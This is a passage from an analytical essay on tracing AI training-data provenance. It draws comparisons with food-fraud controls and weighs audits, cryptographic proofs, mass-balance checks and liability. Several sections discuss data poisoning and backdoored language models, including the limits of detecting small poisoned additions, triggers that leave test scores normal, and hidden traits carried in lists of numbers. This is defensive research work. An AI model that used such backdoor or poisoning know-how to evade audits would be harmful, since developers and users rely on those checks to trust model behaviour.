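3. The auditor looks for stretches of training in which the parameters moved unusually far, and reruns some of them to see whether the declared data produces the same result.

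The new tests use about 1.3% as much computing power as the original training, not counting the reruns. Choi and colleagues tried them on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 trained on 8.8 billion tokens. When they joined checkpoints from two different runs, the parameters jumped at the join and the model showed no sign of having memorised earlier data. Invented checkpoints added to smooth over such a jump failed the memorisation test.

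Undeclared data was harder to catch. The researchers added 5% extra text, all code from GitHub, to one of the 18 stretches between checkpoints. The memorisation test missed it, because an auditor can't test documents they have never seen, but the parameters changed suspiciously much over that stretch and a rerun exposed the difference. The added code was roughly 25 million tokens, about 60 times as much as the 250 poisoned documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect small additions or inserted backdoors.

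Their auditor also needs suitable hardware and access to the developer's secrets. The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists a related unsolved problem, how to prove that a developer left particular licensed data out of a training set. After a recall, customers would want the same kind of proof that the developer had retrained without lot B-4.

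Zero-knowledge proofs could solve the problem of secrecy, because they let a developer prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the inputs. But they are still extremely slow for training. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) cites an overhead of 518 to 4,200 times the training time for logistic regression, one of the simplest models in use. It favours secure hardware, in which a sealed-off part of a computer signs a statement of what it ran. This is much faster, but on current systems the sealed-off part is usually a whole virtual machine, so separating data cleaning from training would require a separate virtual machine for each.

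Researchers have looked for proofs that need less computation because they prove less. *ZKPROV* (2025) proves that a model is linked to its claimed dataset without proving every training step. *Training Witnesses* (2026) ties compact summaries of the parameters to a record of the run, so that a cheating developer can't confine the damage to a few steps that spot checks would miss. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves only test results. The developer first publishes a code that fixes its model's parameters, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves the score. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The developer can't tune the model to the questions because the parameters are fixed before the auditor chooses them, but the proof involves no training data, and a backdoored model would score normally unless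 a question contained the trigger.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a design that may be more useful against poisoning. The developer commits to its dataset and model in advance, proves that the model was trained on that dataset, and can later answer an auditor's queries with proofs. If this became affordable for large models, someone who discovered a trigger could ask developers whether the phrase appeared in their training data, and the developers could prove their answers without revealing the rest of the data.

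These proofs don't help if the developer honestly declares a poisoned document. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) points out that the party being checked chooses the data. It suggests that each contributor could sign their own records with a separate key, which would prevent a developer from duplicating them. Annotators could also sign their work, so that a vendor couldn't add examples in their names unless it had issued the keys itself and some of the annotators didn't exist.

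### Reading, visiting and counting

A buyer can also inspect the data. If 250 of the 100,000 documents in a vendor's delivery are poisoned, a buyer who reads 1,000 at random has a 92% chance of seeing at least one. If the same 250 are in a crawl of 260 million documents, the chance is about 0.1%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable check on vendors but nearly useless for web text. The buyer also has to recognise the poison, which is easy with gibberish, harder with subtly insecure code, and impossible with lists of numbers like those Cloud and colleagues used to pass on hidden traits.

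Choosing samples carefully can save money. Chris Elliott, who led the horsemeat review, told the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee that he had taken a week to find £360,000 of savings in one big retailer's testing programme. The retailer then spent the money on more tests for authenticity. A data buyer could similarly concentrate its checks on annotators who are new or unusually fast.

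An auditor can test a vendor's records by visiting unannounced. The auditor could pick 20 examples from last month's delivery and ask the vendor to show, that afternoon, who wrote each one, when they were logged in and what they were paid. A vendor that had invented its records would need to have prepared consistent evidence for every example. But many annotators work from home, sometimes for subcontractors the auditor has no right to visit. Even at a well-run office, the auditor would learn little about one dishonest annotator.

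USDA's *National Organic Program (NOP); Strengthening Organic Enforcement* (2023) requires American organic certifiers to make unannounced inspections of at least 5% of their clients each year. If certifiers inspected 5% at random, a farm would have about a 30% chance of a surprise visit in seven years, roughly the length of Randy Constant's grain fraud. They can improve the odds of catching fraud by choosing riskier businesses. They must also refuse clients in places where they couldn't make unannounced visits, and a data buyer could put a similar condition in its contracts.

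The same rule requires a mass balance at every annual inspection. For commissioned data, the equivalent is to check whether the named annotators could have written the delivered examples in the hours billed. Suppose a vendor delivers 30,000 questions with model answers. It names 25 annotators and bills for 160 hours from each. In the buyer's own trial, careful writers took 20 minutes per example, or three an hour:

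$25 \times 160 \times 3 = 12{,}000$

That leaves 18,000 examples unexplained. To write all 30,000, the annotators would have had to finish one every eight minutes without a break. They may be unusually quick, or the trial may have been unrepresentative. But the vendor may also have used a language model, recycled an old dataset or hired people it didn't name. Any of those three would mean that the lot record gives the wrong origin.

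The price is another check. If each example takes 20 minutes, 30,000 examples take 10,000 hours, and the wages alone would be $200,000 at $20 an hour. A vendor who charges $80,000 should have to explain how. Supermarkets could have asked the same question about burgers that cost less than the beef they were supposed to contain.

A vendor could make the totals match by inventing annotators or padding their hours, so the buyer should compare the invoice with something the vendor can't easily forge, such as payments into the annotators' bank accounts. The vendor could also bill two customers for the same 4,000 hours. Each customer would see a plausible invoice, just as each of Constant's buyers saw a plausible amount of grain. The method also can't detect an annotator who writes 100 poisoned examples at a normal pace, because the work would take about 33 hours and the totals would still match.

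### What changed after the food frauds

The organic rule addresses the problem of separate buyers by letting some officials see the whole trade. USDA's *Strengthening Organic Enforcement (SOE) Final Rule Primers* explain that most traders, brokers and importers now need certification even if they never touch the goods. Certifiers must trace selected products through several firms and share their findings with one another when necessary for an investigation, while keeping business secrets confidential. Every imported shipment needs an electronic certificate, which the exporter's certifier issues through a central database.

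This gives the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) totals that no single buyer has. It began enforcing the rule in March 2024, and 95% of the electronic certificates matched customs filings in 2025, according to slides by the head of its organic programme (Tucker, 2026, *National Organic Program (NOP) Update*). Officials also visited Uruguay, which sold the United States $552 million of organic beef in 2025, and confirmed that it had enough organic livestock to supply that much.

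*Organic Insider* (2026), a USDA bulletin reprinted in the Gilmer Mirror, reports that officials blocked 417 tonnes of imports worth $8.3 million in the first half of 2026. Without an estimate of how much fraudulent food got through, these figures can't show whether fraud has fallen.

Cases in USDA's *Organic Insider* show what the new records can and can't detect. Irregular certificate data led investigators to two firms that had imported goods from China without the required certificates, and one firm's supplier later lost its certification temporarily. In another case, a laboratory test found a banned substance in raspberries from a certified Mexican grower, which had sprayed them with equipment that it also used on non-organic onions and hadn't cleaned properly. The certificates couldn't reveal this, because the grower was entitled to them.

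USDA's slides still list mass-balance exercises, oversight of subcontractors and incomplete data as difficulties for the programme. Zach Nunn, a congressman from Iowa, cosponsored a bill in June 2026 because he thinks the law still lets animal feed enter the country on foreign certificates without routine residue tests, according to Ripon Advance's *Nunn cosponsors bipartisan bill to ensure foreign organic food labels meet U.S. standards* (2026).

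In Britain, Elliott's review called for audits that look for fraud, and for somebody to collect intelligence about it. Pat Troop, an expert on the review, told the committee that the Food Standards Agency needed a hub to gather reports from companies, other agencies and other countries, and people to analyse them. The UK government (2014) agreed to set up a food crime unit. A year after the scandal, Elliott joked that everything resembling a beef burger was now DNA tested, which is evidence of more testing but not necessarily of less fraud.

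AI developers have no comparable hub. A developer that catches a vendor selling generated text as human work could warn other customers, but might not want to reveal that it had bought bad data.

Elliott was also impressed by companies that had made fraud less tempting. McDonald's had a short supply chain and contracts that lasted for years, and had replaced only one red-meat supplier in the previous three years. Elsewhere he heard of contracts lasting six or twelve weeks. Producers told him that buyers lowered the price with each new contract, which tempted producers to cut corners. Developers who buy data on short contracts from the cheapest bidder probably create the same temptation.

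### When tracing makes liability stick

Economists have studied a more direct incentive, the threat of having to pay for harm. *Traceability, Liability, and Incentives for Food Safety and Quality* (Pouliot and Sumner, 2008) models a supply chain of farms, marketers and consumers in which either farms or marketers can make food unsafe. If victims can't tell where bad food came from, the firm responsible doesn't pay, so it has less reason to be careful. Better tracing raises the firm's expected costs and gives it a reason to supply safer food.

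A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows how this works. Suppose a precaution reduces the chance of an outbreak by $\Delta p$, and an outbreak does damage $D$. A victim can identify the marketer with probability $t_1$, and the marketer can then identify the farm with probability $t_2$. If the farm pays only when both succeed, the precaution saves it:

$B = \Delta p \times t_1 \times t_2 \times D$

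If the precaution reduces the risk by one percentage point and the damage is $1 million, the precaution is worth $10,000 to the farm when tracing is perfect. If each link works half the time, it is worth $2,500. A farm would spend $5,000 on the precaution only in the first case.

Pouliot and Sumner identify two conditions that weaken the incentive. One is growth in the number of farms and marketers, which makes food less safe. The other is imperfect tracing from consumers to marketers, which weakens the farms' incentive however good their own records are. In the example, if $t_1$ is only 0.1, the precaution would be worth just $1,000 even with perfect farm records. Starbird and Amanor-Boadu (2006), in *Do Inspection and Traceability Provide Incentives for Food Safety?*, add that the effect depends on how accurate inspections are, how much failure costs and how much of that cost the supplier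 bears.

These conditions are discouraging for training data. Here $t_1$ is the chance that somebody harmed by a model can show that the model was poisoned. A company that loses money because of insecure code would first have to discover that a model wrote the code, and then that the flaw came from a backdoor and not an ordinary mistake. The developer would then have to trace the backdoor to a lot, which current attribution methods do unreliably. Lot records help only with this last step.

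Liability also works better on careless suppliers than on attackers. Someone who poisons data and expects to disappear won't worry about paying damages, but a vendor with an office and other customers will, and it is well placed to check its own annotators.

Good records can protect honest suppliers as well. Pouliot and Sumner note in an earlier version of their paper that tracing makes it easier for firms to show they were not responsible. A data vendor that had logged a hash of every document it delivered could show that a poisoned one wasn't among them. Developers could strengthen this incentive with contracts that make a vendor pay for harm traced to any lot whose origin it can't document, but reduce that payment if it reports the problem promptly. Without the second term, the contract would encourage vendors to hide poison they discovered.

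### Reasons to keep poor records

A supplier may still decide it is safer not to know where its data came from. The USDA Economic Research Service notes that very few food firms advertise their safety, and suggests that specific guarantees could expose even the most careful producer to extra liability if something went wrong. It thinks firms may avoid tracing for similar reasons.

AI firms have stronger reasons than food companies to keep their sources secret. A vendor's list of sources would let customers bypass the vendor, and a developer's list would help competitors copy its training mixture. These are mainly reasons not to publish records, and firms could still show them to investigators in confidence. Troop expected food companies to be reluctant to share commercial information too, so firms would need to trust investigators to keep the records confidential.

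Storing the records costs little. It costs more to change every program that handles the data so that it passes on lot codes, and to work out the history of datasets that developers already use. The developer pays for all of this, while much of the benefit goes to people who use the model or bought the same lot.

Copyright is probably the most serious obstacle, because a record that helps trace poisoned data can also show a court which protected works a developer copied and where it got them. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books shows how much such evidence can cost a developer. In the United States, a company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, but it generally has no duty to create detailed records beforehand, so a cautious lawyer might advise against creating them.

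In the same case, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that using the authors' books to train the model was fair use, and so was scanning books that Anthropic had bought, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Under that reasoning, a developer that had bought its books would benefit from records that prove it. Developers who obtained their data lawfully therefore have more reason to keep records than those whose data most needs investigating.

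Lawmakers could forbid copyright owners from using records against a developer that kept them for security. That would encourage better records, but it would also shield developers who had knowingly used pirated works, so authors would have good reason to oppose it. Making lot records compulsory would avoid this problem, but current disclosure laws require little more than summaries.

### When the source is an anonymous web page

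Vendors at least have a name and an address. If the poison came from a comment on a gardening forum, the commenter is most to blame, but the lot record gives only the forum's address. Even if the forum's owner kept logs, the commenter may have used a false name, live abroad or have no money.

The forum's owner is easier to find but hard to sue. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most claims over what their users post. Common Crawl, which copied the page along with two billion others, and whoever compiled the dataset both gave their copies away. To hold either liable, a court would probably have to decide that they owed a duty of care to people they had never dealt with.

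That leaves the developer, who chose to train on the page and sold the resulting model. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and covers injury, damage to property and loss of data. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and can presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. But the order covers only evidence the manufacturer has, so the rule penalises hiding a record more clearly than never making one.

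In Pouliot and Sumner's terms, the open web is a supply chain with millions of farms and almost no chance of tracing harm to any of them. Liability can't make people who write web pages more careful, but it can make developers filter more strictly or buy more of their data from vendors who could share the cost of a mistake. Vendors would struggle to replace a collection the size of FineWeb, so developers would still be training on a lot of text that nobody else could be held liable for.
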